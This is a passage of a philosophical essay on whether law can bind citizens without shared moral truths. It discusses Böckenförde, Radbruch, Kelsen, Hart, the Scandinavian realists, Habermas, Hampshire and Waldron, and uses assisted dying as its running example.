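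A liberal state leaves its citizens free to believe, say and vote for what they like. Böckenförde thought it could survive only if they restrained their own use of this freedom. For instance, they have to be willing to accept an election defeat, or to tell the truth in court when nobody could catch them lying. The state can punish perjury, but it can't force people by law to care about honesty without ceasing to be liberal. It therefore depends on attitudes that its citizens might lose, which Böckenförde called the great gamble it had made for the sake of liberty.

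Compulsion also fails in practice, because forcing people to profess respect for the courts produces only obedience under threat.

Tinnevelt points out that Böckenförde wrote only that the state cannot *guarantee* the attitudes it needs, though readers often take him to mean that it can do nothing to create them. Böckenförde thought the state could support these attitudes, for example by requiring ethics classes alongside religion classes, giving public broadcasters a stronger educational mission, and making sure that officials obey the law themselves.

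People still dispute how far a state may go in this direction. In 2017 Thomas de Maizière, then Germany's interior minister, published ten theses on a German "leading culture", which included the statement "We are not burqa". Michaels, in *Böckenförde Theorem and Burqa Ban*, uses Böckenförde to argue against this position. Böckenförde opposed bans on headscarves because he thought they would undermine the character of the liberal state, apart from the rights of the women who wore them. Michaels extends the argument to the bans on face veils that France and Belgium adopted in 2010 and 2011. Michaels also thinks the argument has limits, since Böckenförde was writing with Christianity, and especially Catholicism, in mind.

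It is also unclear how much agreement the state needs. In the version that introduces Reset DOC's *The dilemma of the liberal State*, the inner regulation comes from individuals' moral substance and from "a homogeneous society". If homogeneity is a condition, most modern countries have already lost the gamble. A critic in Reset DOC's *Falling back into the arms of Hegel* objects that Böckenförde took too little account of pluralism, which results when free people use their reason, and underestimated how much solidarity a society can generate. The critic describes how a suspicious armed truce gradually became a constitution everyone shared. If that can be repeated, it would be a way out of MacIntyre's civil war.

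Taken literally, Böckenförde's sentence is also less alarming than it sounds, because no state can guarantee its citizens' loyalty. Dictatorships have often lost it suddenly. His more interesting claim is that a liberal state has given up some of the tools that other states use to secure loyalty. His argument doesn't show whether this makes a liberal state less stable, which is an empirical question.

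### What people ought to do and what they will do

In his Munich lecture, Habermas divided Böckenförde's problem into two doubts, which the five-premise argument conflates. The first is whether anybody can justify political rule without religion once law is whatever legislators enact. The second is whether citizens with different world views will be motivated to support such a state as more than a *modus vivendi*.

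Premises 1 to 4 concern justified authority, because they are about what the losers have *reason* to do. Premise 5 is about what people *will* do, which depends largely on perceived legitimacy. The phrase "in doubt" obscures this change of subject because it could mean either that philosophers cannot prove the norm or that citizens have stopped believing it. Leff in effect concedes that one kind of doubt can exist without the other when he says that the Constitution works as long as people accept it, since people can accept it without anyone having answered his question.

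The two halves of the argument connect only if people eventually stop believing in a norm nobody can justify. This may be true of people who have to think hard about a ruling, such as a doctor whose patient has asked for help to die. But most citizens probably never ask why majorities should prevail, just as most people never ask about the foundations of arithmetic. Their belief in majority rule might last for generations, or it might collapse the first time a vote goes badly for them.

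Premise 5 also leaves out some motives. The losers may comply because they believe, without proof, that the court is entitled to decide, and they may believe this for different reasons. A Catholic may think that God wants her to respect lawful government, while her secular neighbour thinks that everyone deserves an equal say. Like Sunstein's judges, they can agree on the procedure without agreeing why. So the argument shows at most that each loser needs *some* norm, not that they all need the same one. MacIntyre could fairly reply that the two neighbours may stop agreeing on the procedure once a law permits what one of them regards as murder.

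The three motives it does list also respond differently to shifts in power. Fear and advantage plainly change with power, but habit is different, since generals who have always taken orders from civilians may keep doing so long after they could have seized the government.

Recent history gives premise 5 limited support. According to a Freedom House report that Tinnevelt cites, political rights and civil liberties declined worldwide for the seventeenth consecutive year in 2022, although the gap between the number of countries getting worse and the number improving was the narrowest of that period. Freedom House was especially worried about leaders who won office through elections and then rewrote the rules to keep it. These leaders complied with the procedure while it helped them to power and stopped when they no longer needed it, as the premise predicts. But the figures don't show whether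 doubt about law's moral basis contributed. Ambitious politicians might have done the same in countries where almost everyone believed in the constitution.

### Which premise to give up

Raz would reject premise 2. On his account, a loser has reason to comply because deferring to the court helps her better follow reasons she already has. The court's standing results from this, so it cannot be the source of her reason to comply. Defenders of fair procedure, including Habermas, reject the second half of premise 4. They think a procedure that gives everyone an equal say already contains a norm, so none has to come from outside. They can add that "the vote was fair" is not a bare fact of the kind premise 3 describes.

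People who think law could hold as a mere convention reject premise 5, because each person may gain from doing what everyone else does, whoever is in charge. People who think trust in courts rests on experience and doesn't need philosophy also reject it.

Kelsen's reply is harder to classify. He thought doubt about absolute values was an argument for democracy. If he was right, a person can doubt every moral absolute without doubting the norm that gives a vote its authority, so the argument fails to connect moral scepticism with the doubt that premise 5 describes. A natural law theorist can accept all five premises, because she thinks the norm exists and people have good reason to believe in it.

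The argument is most uncomfortable for someone who accepts premises 1 to 4 and thinks there are no moral truths. She must conclude that an opponent of assisted dying has no moral reason to respect a vote that permits it. But the opponent's claim that the law permits murder is equally open to the challenge "sez who?", so the opponent has no moral reason to resist the law either.

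## Does doubt about moral truth strengthen or weaken law?

The five-premise argument treats doubt as a threat to law, but Gustav Radbruch and Hans Kelsen, two leading legal philosophers of the Weimar years, thought doubt was one of the best reasons to accept law. Radbruch, a law professor and Social Democrat, was Germany's justice minister in the early 1920s. Kelsen had helped draft Austria's constitution of 1920.

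Both were value relativists, who hold that nobody can show an ultimate value judgment to be true for everyone. A relativist in this sense can have firm views about assisted dying, and may even think there is a right answer. She only denies that anyone can prove it to a person who starts from different values. The more radical view that there are no moral truths at all raises the further problem of what it could mean for law to bind anybody.

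### Radbruch: somebody has to decide

Radbruch's *Legal Philosophy* came out in 1932 and appears in English in *The Legal Philosophies of Lask, Radbruch, and Dabin* (1950). Like Hume, Radbruch held that an "ought" can only follow from another "ought", so every justification ends in a value judgment that nothing further justifies. On his view, a philosopher can tell someone which means her goal requires and which deeper assumptions it commits her to, but can't prove that she should have that goal.

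Radbruch argued that people who live together need common rules, and that if each followed her own sense of justice, they would give one another contradictory instructions. He concluded that because reason cannot choose between their views, "somebody must lay down what is to be legal", and it must be somebody with enough power to enforce the decision against those who disagree.

Radbruch thought power mattered to law because people can only rely on rules that somebody enforces, but he didn't think power itself made law binding. A man with a pistol can force people to accept worthless paper as payment, but the paper does not become money. Radbruch called the benefit of having rules people can rely on legal certainty, and included in it the peace that law creates between people with conflicting views. Vinx (2025), in *Radbruch's Legal Philosophy*, finds the same argument in the 1914 first edition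 of Radbruch's book, so it was not a response to the troubles of the Weimar Republic.

Radbruch believed the argument depended on relativism. If people could know with scientific clarity what justice requires, he thought, any statute that conflicted with justice would lose its validity, as an error does once exposed.

He probably gave relativism too much credit here. Suppose there is a proof about assisted dying that few people can follow. The rest would go on disagreeing and would still need a common rule, just as Hobbes's accountants need a judge even though their sum has a correct answer. People need a decision when argument fails to end their disagreement, whether or not anyone could in principle know the truth.

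The argument also makes a value judgment, that peace and certainty are worth having. According to Vinx, Radbruch thought everyone has an interest in them, whatever their conception of justice. Most people probably do share that interest to some extent, but someone who thinks doctors are murdering their patients may not rank it first.

### What judges and citizens owe the law

Radbruch accepted that people need not obey every law. He thought law had to serve justice, expediency and legal certainty, and in 1932 he ranked none of these above the others. When they conflict, a citizen has to follow her conscience, which will usually tell her to obey but may reject some "shameful laws". He gave the German law of 1878 against the socialists as an example. The Social Democrats' programme had promised to pursue their aims by all legal means, and at a congress in 1880 they deleted the word "legal".

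Radbruch gave judges no such freedom. They had to ask only what the law required, not whether it was just. He wrote that we despise a parson who preaches against his convictions but respect a judge who applies a law he thinks wrong, because the judge still provides legal certainty when he can't provide justice. This argument would have given a judge who thought the law on assisted dying was cruel a reason to apply it to Tony Nicklinson. As Vinx points out, that reason is a moral one. Radbruch told judges to ignore their moral views on the bench because he thought the consequences would be bad if they didn't.

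The advice is safe only if lawmakers are trying to be just. Vinx reads Radbruch's relativism as a kind of value pluralism, which leaves room for many conceptions of justice but not for every goal someone might have. Law must consist of general rules that treat equal cases equally, according to some coherent idea of what law is for. Radbruch assumed that any legislature would stay within those limits. The Nazis did not, and in 1946 he argued that judges should refuse to apply extremely unjust statutes.

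Radbruch remained a relativist after the Nazis dismissed him from his professorship in 1933. In a lecture published the following year, he argued that relativism supported freedom of opinion, the rule of law and democracy. He reasoned that if nobody can prove a political view, nobody is entitled to suppress the others, so the relativist should tolerate every view except one that claims the right to silence the rest. The historian Morris argues that the lecture took an entirely different position from Radbruch's 1932 book, but Casanova thinks this is wrong. The book gives Casanova some support, since its preface already describes relativism as a presupposition of democracy, and a footnote says that rulers may end the struggle for power between rival legal views but must leave people free to go on arguing about them.

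### Kelsen: voting without a right answer

Kelsen connected relativism more closely with majority rule. *Absolutism and Relativism in Philosophy and Politics* (Kelsen, 1948) compares absolutism and relativism in philosophy with autocracy and democracy in government. Absolutists believe that reality and values exist independently of human knowledge, and Kelsen thought this belief went naturally with autocracy. If a few people know what is good, it makes little sense to count the votes of those who don't. *Relativism and Leadership in Hans Kelsen's Theory of Democracy* (2026) explains that he found this reasoning in Plato and in the Catholic Church's nineteenth-century slogan "authority, not the majority!" If nobody has such knowledge, it can't give anyone a right to rule.

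Kelsen bases his case for majority rule on freedom. Ideally, people would obey only laws they had chosen, but a society that required unanimity could hardly make laws. Simple majority rule comes closest to the ideal. If 100 people vote on whether to change a law, at least 51 must want the change. If it took 67 votes, 34 people could keep a law that the other 66 wanted to repeal, and most people would live under a law they rejected. Unlike Rousseau, Kelsen doesn't have to tell the outvoted minority that it misjudged the common good, so opponents of assisted dying can lose a vote without anyone claiming that the vote proved them wrong.

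The same reasoning gives the minority some protection. Its view may be the majority's in ten years, but only if its members can speak, organise and vote in the meantime, so Kelsen thought democracy required legally protected freedoms. He also wanted parties to compromise, which *Compromised Truth* (Sferrazza Papa, 2023) describes as abandoning what separates people in favour of what unites them. In Kelsen's words, every value must "be prepared to abdicate its position and make room for others". *Hans Kelsen and the Case for Democracy* (Baume, 2013) notes that he applied this to leaders too, who in a democracy hold office for a limited time and have to put up with criticism.

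### Pilate's vote

Kelsen ended *The Essence and Value of Democracy* (1920, enlarged 1929) with the trial of Jesus in John's Gospel. Jesus tells Pontius Pilate, the Roman governor, that he has come to bear witness to the truth, and Pilate asks, "What is truth?" Kelsen presents Pilate as a sceptic from an old and tired civilisation who puts the matter to a vote because he does not know the answer. Pilate offers to release Jesus, but the crowd asks for Barabbas, a robber.

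Kelsen knew that readers might see this as an argument against democracy. He accepted the objection only if they were as certain of their political truth as the Son of God was of his, and were prepared to enforce it with bloodshed if necessary.

This is an effective reply to politicians who want to rule because they think they are right. But Pilate had just told the crowd that he found no fault in Jesus, and most people think a crowd should not decide whether to execute an innocent man. This usual objection to the vote doesn't require special access to religious truth. Kelsen could say that democracy has to protect dissenters because they may win a later vote. That is a reason to spare Jesus, but a strange one, because it makes the wrong of killing him depend on how his death affects future elections.

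Radbruch thought Pilate was a poor model for a relativist. He preferred the hero of Gotthold Ephraim Lessing's play *Nathan the Wise* (1779), who tells a story about three brothers with identical rings, of which at most one is the genuine heirloom. Nobody can tell which, so a judge advises each brother to trust his own ring and show its power by the way he lives. Unlike Pilate, who gives up deciding for himself because he can't find the truth, the brothers act on beliefs they can't prove. Their attitude seems more useful for settling a dispute, because the losers don't have to care less about the question. A citizen can vote against assisted dying, campaign against it all her life, and still accept that her opponents have reached their view honestly.

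### Does relativism refute itself?

If Kelsen says that moral truth is always relative to the person judging, he seems to be claiming at least one truth that is not relative. Gibbs (2024), in *The Foundations of Constitutional Democracy*, discusses a reply by the political theorist Carlo Accetti, who distinguishes first-order from second-order claims. "Doctors must never help patients to die" is a first-order moral claim. "Nobody can prove that doctors must never help patients to die" is a second-order claim about the first. A relativist can consistently say that the second claim is true for everyone, because saying something about a moral claim is different from making one.

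Gibbs accepts that this may avoid the contradiction if Kelsen can explain what the second-order claim is based on. But he thinks Kelsen goes beyond second-order claims when he recommends democracy because relativism is true, since he is then telling people how to live. If Kelsen means that everybody ought to support democracy, he is asserting the kind of universal value he denies. If he is only expressing a preference, other people are free to ignore it.

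Kelsen would probably have accepted the weaker description. He said that relativism and democracy were connected by "congeniality", not logical necessity, and that choosing relativism was a personal decision. He chose it because he was a scientist and thought science could only prosper with the freedom and tolerance that relativism allowed. This is consistent, but it means his argument will mainly persuade people who already value freedom.

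### Why should a relativist prefer democracy?

In a 1921 newspaper article, Benito Mussolini presented Fascism as relativist. He reasoned that if all ideologies are fictions of equal value, everyone is entitled to create his own and impose it with all the energy he has. Mussolini and Kelsen started from similar doubts and reached opposite conclusions, so something other than doubt must explain the difference.

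Kelsen's argument relies on a belief in equality. He moves from the claim that nobody can prove one person's values better than another's to the claim that everyone's judgment deserves equal respect. Gibbs asks how Kelsen can call different judgments equally valid if there is no objective standard for comparing them. Kelsen's step does seem mistaken, because the lack of a standard for comparing judgments doesn't make them equal.

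In a 1955 essay, Kelsen tried to fill the gap with psychology. He described the democrat as someone who "wants freedom not only for himself but also for the others" because he sees others as essentially like himself. This is an attractive character, but a relativist may lack it and an absolutist may have it. For example, many people have defended religious freedom because they believed that God gave everyone a conscience.

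Sferrazza Papa adds that people don't give up their worldviews the way scientists give up refuted theories, and that a democracy has to exclude values that would destroy it. Kelsen opposed such exclusion, writing in 1932 that democrats must not resort to dictatorship to save democracy and must stay loyal to their flag even when the ship is sinking. Two years later, Radbruch refused to extend tolerance to the intolerant. Both men were relativists, and relativism alone doesn't show which of them was right.

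Doubt does not clearly make the losing side more willing to comply. An opponent of assisted dying who becomes less certain that it is murder has less reason to defy a law that allows it, but if she also becomes less certain that majorities deserve respect, she has less reason to obey. Radbruch and Kelsen mostly considered doubt about the moral question itself. Whether doubt strengthens law in practice depends on which belief it weakens more, and the losing side's respect for parliament may well weaken more easily than their convictions about killing.

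### The natural law reply

After the Second World War, several Christian thinkers argued that relativism had prepared the way for dictatorship, and that the new democracies would relapse unless they had an ethical basis. The Swiss theologian Emil Brunner said that once legal theorists gave up absolute standards of justice, law rested only on "the will of the ruling power". Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian, thought a religious ethic would make people more committed to democratic principles. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain held that natural law comes from human nature, and that people know it mainly by inclination, before they can form theories about it. He thought Christianity had helped people grasp this law more fully and so adopt democracy.

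Kelsen's main reply to all three, in his 1955 essay, was that they were relativists in disguise. Brunner distinguished unchanging heavenly justice from worldly justice, which depends on historical circumstances, and Niebuhr admitted that principles of political morality contain "relative and contingent factors". Gibbs responds that natural law theorists have always expected lawmakers to adapt general principles to local conditions. He seems right, since a principle that requires governments to protect life can allow many different speed limits and still forbid drivers to run people over.

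Kelsen also denied that Christianity had any essential connection with democracy. Christians had accepted many forms of government, and New Testament letters contained instructions for subjects to obey their rulers and slaves their masters. If Christian belief had helped democracies to work, he said, that concerned democracy's effectiveness and not its essence. Gibbs thinks Kelsen thereby conceded what Maritain and the others were really arguing. He did concede a lot if the question is whether democracies last, since that is a question about effectiveness.

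Kelsen attributed the rise of Nazism to economic and political causes, and said it had ended "not by an improved philosophy or religion, but by hard facts". But if ideas matter so little, it is hard to see why democracy should need relativism either.

None of this shows that a society of relativists would relapse. Vinx notes that legal positivists were over-represented among Weimar Germany's defenders of democracy, while most natural law theorists of the period became willing collaborators with the Nazis. These were small groups of academics, so we can infer little from their behaviour about what keeps ordinary citizens loyal. But it does cast some doubt on the claim that belief in moral absolutes protects people against dictatorship, since people can believe in absolute moral truths and be terribly wrong about what they are.

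Maritain himself did not insist that everyone have the same moral reasons. He liked to tell a story from the late 1940s, when UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, was consulting thinkers about human rights. People with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, and said they agreed as long as "no one asks us why". Maritain still thought the reasons mattered, and that his own were the right ones. His position therefore fits a weaker version of the natural law argument, in which citizens need moral reasons to support democracy but may have different ones.

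### Validity as an assumption or a practice

Radbruch could still appeal to the value of peace. Someone who believes there are no moral truths cannot say that peace is truly valuable, so she needs another account of what people mean when they call a law binding.

In Kelsen's account, a by-law is valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute is valid because the constitution authorises it. An earlier constitution may have provided for the present one, but eventually the chain reaches a first constitution that no earlier law authorised. Kelsen said that lawyers then presuppose a *basic norm*, roughly that people ought to behave as the first constitution prescribes. Nobody enacted this norm, but lawyers assume it whenever they treat an official's demand as a legal obligation and not merely as a threat.

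People can decline to make the assumption. Kelsen originally said that an anarchist would do so, and would see only power relations where others saw law. He corrected himself in the 1960 edition of his *Pure Theory of Law*, because an anarchist who taught law could describe it as a system of valid norms without approving of it. So the basic norm supports only the conditional statement that if one treats this order as law, people ought, legally speaking, to follow the by-law. In the five-premise argument, the basic norm serves as the further norm that gives a procedure its standing, but Kelsen offers a doubter no reason to accept it.

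Kelsen's basic norm also depends on who holds power. He thought that lawyers presuppose a basic norm only for a legal order that people by and large obey, so after a successful revolution they presuppose a new one. Radbruch saw that legal reasoning alone could not justify choosing one order over another. He wrote that a purely legal analysis could not even deny the validity of orders from a madman who believed himself to be king. Radbruch had a similar "fundamental norm", which required people to obey whoever held supreme power, but he based it on the value of keeping the peace. Kelsen wanted legal science to do without such value judgments, so his norm lacks that support.

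Hart replaced Kelsen's assumption with a social fact, the custom officials share for deciding what counts as law, which he called the *rule of recognition*. In Britain, for example, officials accept that what the Crown in Parliament enacts is law. *The Architecture of Jurisprudence* (Coleman, 2011) explains that the rule of recognition can exist or not exist, but cannot be valid or invalid. Hart compared asking whether it is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris was itself correct.

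An observer has to look at more than regular behaviour to find out whether such a rule exists. A visitor who watches traffic for a day can predict that cars will stop at red lights, but the drivers treat the light as a signal to stop and criticise anyone who drives through it. Hart called this attitude the *internal point of view*, and said that a legal system can exist only if officials take it towards the rule of recognition. They may do so from habit, self-interest or a wish to do what others do, so they need not believe in any moral truth. This explains how a society of sceptics could have law, but it doesn't show that an official who stops accepting the rule has made a mistake.

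### Binding force as an illusion

A group of Scandinavian philosophers and lawyers concluded that law's binding force was an illusion, though they agreed that law worked. The Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström argued in 1911 that moral judgments express feelings and so can't be true or false. He later applied a similar criticism to legal rights and duties, which people imagine as invisible powers and bonds. He traced these ideas to magical beliefs behind the ceremonies of early Roman law.

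His follower Karl Olivecrona explained how an illusion could have such large effects. In *Law as Fact* (1939), he argued that binding force exists only in people's minds, but that a parliament can make use of their belief in it. People learn from childhood to respect laws passed in the proper form. When a new statute is passed that way, officials and citizens change their behaviour, and they know that the state backs the statute with organised force.

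The Danish jurist Alf Ross made the point with an invented tribe in his essay "Tû-Tû" (1957). Its members believe that a person who eats the chief's food becomes *tû-tû* and must undergo a purification ceremony. Nothing in the world corresponds to being *tû-tû*, but the word connects an event with a consequence. Ross thought that legal terms such as "ownership" worked in the same way. Suppose there are three ways to become an owner, such as buying, inheriting and long possession, and four legal consequences of being one. A legal code that uses the word "ownership" needs only seven rules, rather than the twelve it would need to connect each way directly with each consequence.

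This shows why a lawyer can talk about ownership without believing in an invisible bond between people and houses. But people might not carry on as before if everyone lost that belief. An islander who learned that *tû-tû* referred to nothing might well ask why he should go through with the ceremony. Olivecrona could answer that feelings of obligation often survive the beliefs that produced them, as when a lapsed believer still feels guilty about breaking a fast.

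Sweden offers weak evidence for his side. Hägerström's ideas influenced Swedish lawyers for decades, including Vilhelm Lundstedt, a law professor and member of parliament, and the country remained democratic and law-abiding. But most Swedes had probably never read any of these writers, so this is at best evidence that a legal system can survive scepticism among its lawyers.

### Setting a standard and giving a reason

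The rules of chess forbid moving a bishop straight ahead. A player who does so breaks the rule whatever she thinks of chess, but she may have no reason to care if she is only amusing a small child. The rule sets a standard, but something else, such as a promise to play properly, has to give her a reason to follow it. Some philosophers call such norms "formally" normative, in contrast to "robustly" normative ones, which settle what people really ought to do.

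Watson, in *In What Sense Is Law a Moral Practice?*, discusses a driver like those in Alexander and Sherwin's example, who reaches a stop sign on an empty road while hurrying for a morally important reason. She might think the law requires her to stop and still ask whether she should. Watson uses the case to examine the claim that all legal duties are moral duties, which he finds in Hershovitz's later book *Law Is a Moral Practice* (2023) and rejects. If the claim were true, the driver's question would be confused, because once she knew what the law demanded, she would already know whether she morally ought to do it.

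If there are no moral truths, it matters a great deal whether legal duties are moral duties. If they all are, there are no legal duties either, and a court that convicts a doctor of breaking the law on assisted dying is mistaken about the law. But if legal rules are like the rules of chess, the court could be right that the doctor broke the law even though she had no moral duty to obey it.

Moral error theorists hold that moral judgments are meant to describe facts but always fail to, just as statements about witches fail because there are no witches. Jonas Olson, who defends this view in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), objects to reasons that are supposed to apply to people regardless of what they want or which rules they follow. He doesn't object to statements about what is correct in chess, grammar or law. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Richard Joyce also leaves room for reasons that depend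 on a person's own aims. So a doctor who wants to keep her licence still has a reason to follow the statute. But courts claim that she must follow it even if she doesn't care about her licence, and error theorists have to reject that claim if it is about what she really ought to do.

David Enoch, who believes in moral facts, argues that law gives people reasons by "triggering" ones they already had. When a grocer raises the price of milk, he gives his customers a reason to buy less of it, but only because they already had a reason to save money. In the same way, a new rule about which side of the road to use triggers drivers' existing reason to avoid collisions. If error theory is right, a statute can't trigger moral reasons, because there are none. It can still trigger reasons that come from what people want, including the wish to stay out of prison.

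Error theorists do not necessarily want people to stop thinking in moral terms. Joyce suggests that people could treat morality as a useful fiction, which would help them resist temptation. Olson thinks they could keep their moral beliefs in daily life and remember the theory only when they do philosophy. Either approach might be enough to make someone return a borrowed book, but a doctor seems less likely to let a patient die in agony out of respect for a law whose authority she regards as fictional.

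A person who wants above all to live in peace with her neighbours has a reason to comply with a vote because it was a vote, whatever it decided. This reason is content-independent and doesn't require any moral facts. Someone who wants above all to stop doctors from helping patients to die does not have this reason, and if error theory is true, nobody can truthfully tell her that she ought to want something else.

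## Can a fair procedure supply its own authority?

Defenders of fair procedure think that opponents of assisted dying have a moral reason to respect the vote, even if they care more about stopping doctors than about keeping the peace. They reject the five-premise argument's claim that the norm behind a procedure must come from outside it. In their view, if everyone affected had a chance to speak and every vote counted equally, that fairness gives the losers a reason to respect the result, whatever they think of it.

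### Moral argument inside the law

Weber claimed that people accept modern law because they believe in its legality. Habermas (1986), in *Law and Morality*, asked what about legality could justify this belief. Weber's answer was that lawyers had arranged the law into an orderly system, its rules were general, and judges and officials applied them by strict procedures. He thought these features were rational in a sense independent of morality.

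Habermas replied that strict procedures, general rules and an orderly system do not make law legitimate without moral grounds. Strict procedures make official decisions predictable, but a society may reasonably give up some predictability to share out opportunities more equally. General rules appeal to people largely because they treat like cases alike, which is a moral principle. An orderly system earns respect only if people can accept the principles that organise it. He also pointed to the class struggles of the nineteenth century. The states of that period came closest to Weber's model, but only the classes that gained most from them and their liberal ideologists found them legitimate, if anyone did.

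He concluded that legality produces legitimacy only if legal procedures leave room for moral argument. In courts and parliaments, people have to give reasons, and their opponents can attack those reasons by appealing to principles such as human dignity, which modern constitutions have turned into law. Legal rules limit the argument through deadlines, burdens of proof and rules about who may speak, but they don't determine which side has the better case.

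Habermas thought of moral argument as a procedure too. He held that anyone who argues seriously has to assume that everybody affected could take part freely and equally, and that only the better argument will prevail. No real debate meets this ideal, but people can use it to criticise real ones. If a parliament refused to hear disabled people before voting on assisted dying, disabled people could object to the procedure without first proving that assisted dying is wrong.

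Moral argument can't replace law, because it may not end in time or produce a clear answer, and people who find it convincing may still fail to act on it. It is also unreasonable to expect someone to follow even a well-justified norm if nobody else will. Law provides a deadline, a definite answer and some assurance that others will comply. So on this view there are moral reasons for having law, as well as moral arguments within it.

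But the opponent may take part in a long and fair debate and still think her side had the better argument. At most she could say that the winners had given reasons she understood. If sincere and well-informed people would still disagree about assisted dying however long they talked, no law on the subject would win everyone's agreement even under ideal conditions. Habermas also admitted in 1986 that he had no satisfactory model of how parliaments, where parties compete for power, could meet his standard.

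### What citizens have to bring

Habermas was more confident by 2004, when he answered Böckenförde in Munich. Jiménez Lobeira's *Pre-political Foundations of the Democratic Constitutional State* quotes his claim that the liberal state's constitution "can satisfy its own need for legitimacy in a self-sufficient manner". German legal theorists had traditionally thought that a constitution restrained a state that already existed and that rested on something older than law, such as a prince's sovereignty or the ethos of a people. Habermas replied that in a democracy the citizens create state power by giving themselves a constitution. On his account, none of that power predates the constitution, so it doesn't need religion or national feeling to justify it.

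The democratic process has to meet demanding conditions to supply its own authority. Everyone must be able to join the debate, which requires both personal liberties and political rights. A majority that silenced its critics would therefore damage the source of its own authority.

Habermas was less sure about citizens' motives. As people subject to the law, citizens only have to stay within its limits, but as its joint authors they also have to consider the common good and sometimes make sacrifices for strangers, which no statute can make them do. He thought a legal duty to vote would be as out of place in a constitutional state as solidarity by decree. Australia does require people to vote, though it cannot make them vote unselfishly.

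Böckenförde asked what could hold free individuals together if nothing united them beforehand. Habermas answered that the democratic process does. When Germans argued about immigration or the Iraq war, they were also arguing about what their constitution meant and how they wanted to understand themselves. Years of debate about the Holocaust had made them more aware of the constitution's value. Habermas called this attachment to the constitution constitutional patriotism, and stressed that people acquire it through their own country's history, not by admiring abstract principles.

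But Habermas conceded that civic solidarity can disappear. He worried mainly that world markets, which no government controls, might turn citizens into isolated individuals who use their rights as weapons against one another. He treated it as an open empirical question whether a modern society could stay stable on secular resources alone. In the published part of his exchange with Ratzinger, he said that the state has an interest in treating every cultural source of solidarity with care, including religious communities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he also thought democratic self-determination needed some local solidarity, based on a shared history and, to some extent, a shared way of life.

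This brings him closer to Böckenförde than his claim of self-sufficiency suggests. He mainly added that democratic argument helps produce the attitudes a liberal state needs. It probably does sometimes, but a bitter campaign over assisted dying could leave the losers feeling that they have little in common with the winners.

### Hearing the other side

The English philosopher Stuart Hampshire expected much less from argument. He thought people would always disagree about what is good, because their memories, loyalties and imaginations differ, and he saw nothing to regret in this. In *Justice Is Conflict*, Hampshire (1996) argued that ideas of a just outcome vary from place to place, but that one rule of procedure turns up nearly everywhere. Lawyers call it *audi alteram partem*, or "hear the other side". Almost every society has to judge quarrels, choose between policies such as war and peace,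 and work out who was to blame for a disaster. In each case somebody has to weigh opposing arguments, and a judge who listens to only one party is unfair by almost anyone's standards.

Fair procedure also requires an institution with recognised rules, though Hampshire thought the details were mostly historical accidents. He gave the example of a duel, in which the Russian poet Alexander Pushkin died, and contrasted it with the pub brawl that killed the English playwright Christopher Marlowe. People have always felt that these are different kinds of death, because a duel has rules that deny either side an unfair advantage. The example also shows that such fairness can guarantee little, since nobody today thinks the better shot must have been right about the quarrel.

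Some people's morality has no place for fair hearings. Hampshire argued that even they rely on the principle of hearing both sides whenever they pursue their own ends, because everyone who makes a decision weighs considerations for and against it. He thought that children learn to do this by watching adults argue and then holding similar arguments in their heads.

This doesn't seem to be enough. A fanatic can consider her opponents' arguments in private, decide that they are worthless, and forbid anyone to repeat them. She has weighed both sides without treating anybody fairly. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* addresses the same problem of how to justify fair hearing as the basis for dealing justly with conflicts of value. Hampshire could add that people have a right to be heard by those who are going to coerce them. But that is a moral claim about what people owe one another, and a person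 can think without accepting it.

The rule also doesn't establish who should decide once both sides have spoken. A king could listen to everyone and then do as he liked. Hampshire regarded democracy as one form of government among others, and denied that popular support makes a bad policy any better. When his side lost, he said, it would "sadly follow the democratic rules" and expect its opponents to do the same. But he allowed that in exceptional circumstances people may put other values, such as avoiding widespread misery and preserving life, above fair procedure. The two sides in the dispute over assisted dying think these same values are at stake.

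### Why count heads?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a reason for accepting a majority's decision that, unlike Kelsen's, does not rely on relativism. There may be a correct answer about assisted dying, but sincere people disagree about what it is, and doctors and police need to know what the law allows despite this disagreement. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) considers the suggestion that a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates somebody's rights. He replies that this rule would only restart the argument, because people disagree about which laws violate rights.

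Waldron distinguishes how good a procedure's results are from who is entitled to take part in it. A stranger on a bus may judge better than a parent whether a child deserves punishment, but the decision is still the parent's. Similarly, he thinks citizens are entitled to a say in the laws that bind them, even if a panel of experts would make fewer mistakes. He criticises Raz for caring only about results.

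An outvoted citizen may ask why these legislators decided the matter, and why by majority vote. Waldron would answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them. He would add that majority voting does not favour either answer in advance, and that it gives each person's opinion as much weight as it can have while everyone's counts equally. If she defies the result, she is in effect giving her own judgment more weight than her neighbours'.

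Someone who opposed the law doesn't have to change her mind once parliament passes it, as she would have to on Rousseau's account. She can think both that parliament should have rejected the law and that the law should stand because parliament passed it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this a paradox of democracy. Waldron points out that it can arise for anyone who has one view about what is right and another about how to decide when people disagree. For instance, someone who thinks judges should have the last word will sometimes think they have used it badly.

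### Judges count heads too

This is also the basis of Waldron's case against judicial review of legislation, which lets judges refuse to apply a statute that they think violates rights. Presidents nominate the nine justices of the US Supreme Court and senators confirm them, so the justices have some connection with voters, but a much weaker one than legislators have. When the justices disagree, they also decide by majority vote, so five can defeat four. Majority voting among citizens respects each person's equal claim to a say, but Waldron sees no such claim among the justices, because they do not represent anybody.

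Waldron returned to the question in *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?* (2014), which divides the possible justifications for majority rule into arguments from efficiency, from fairness, and from the chance of reaching the right answer. The best-known argument of the last kind is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each of three judges independently has a 60% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 65% of the time. With 101 judges, the figure rises to about 98%. Waldron observes that this argument would support majority voting in a legislature, which has many more voters, at least as well. However, if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. People who disagree about assisted dying also disagree about which voters tend to get such questions right.

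Defenders of judicial review often say that judges only enforce rights that the people themselves have enacted. Waldron replies that bills of rights use abstract language that people can support even when they disagree about particular rights, so somebody still has to decide how the text applies.

He limits his argument to countries with well-functioning elections and courts, where most people take rights seriously. His evidence that legislators can handle such questions includes the British parliamentary debates of the 1960s on abortion, homosexuality and capital punishment. He accepts that courts may have to protect minorities where prejudice has distorted politics. This is a large exception, because a minority facing prejudice and a majority that denies it will disagree about whether the exception applies.

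### Disagreeing about how to decide

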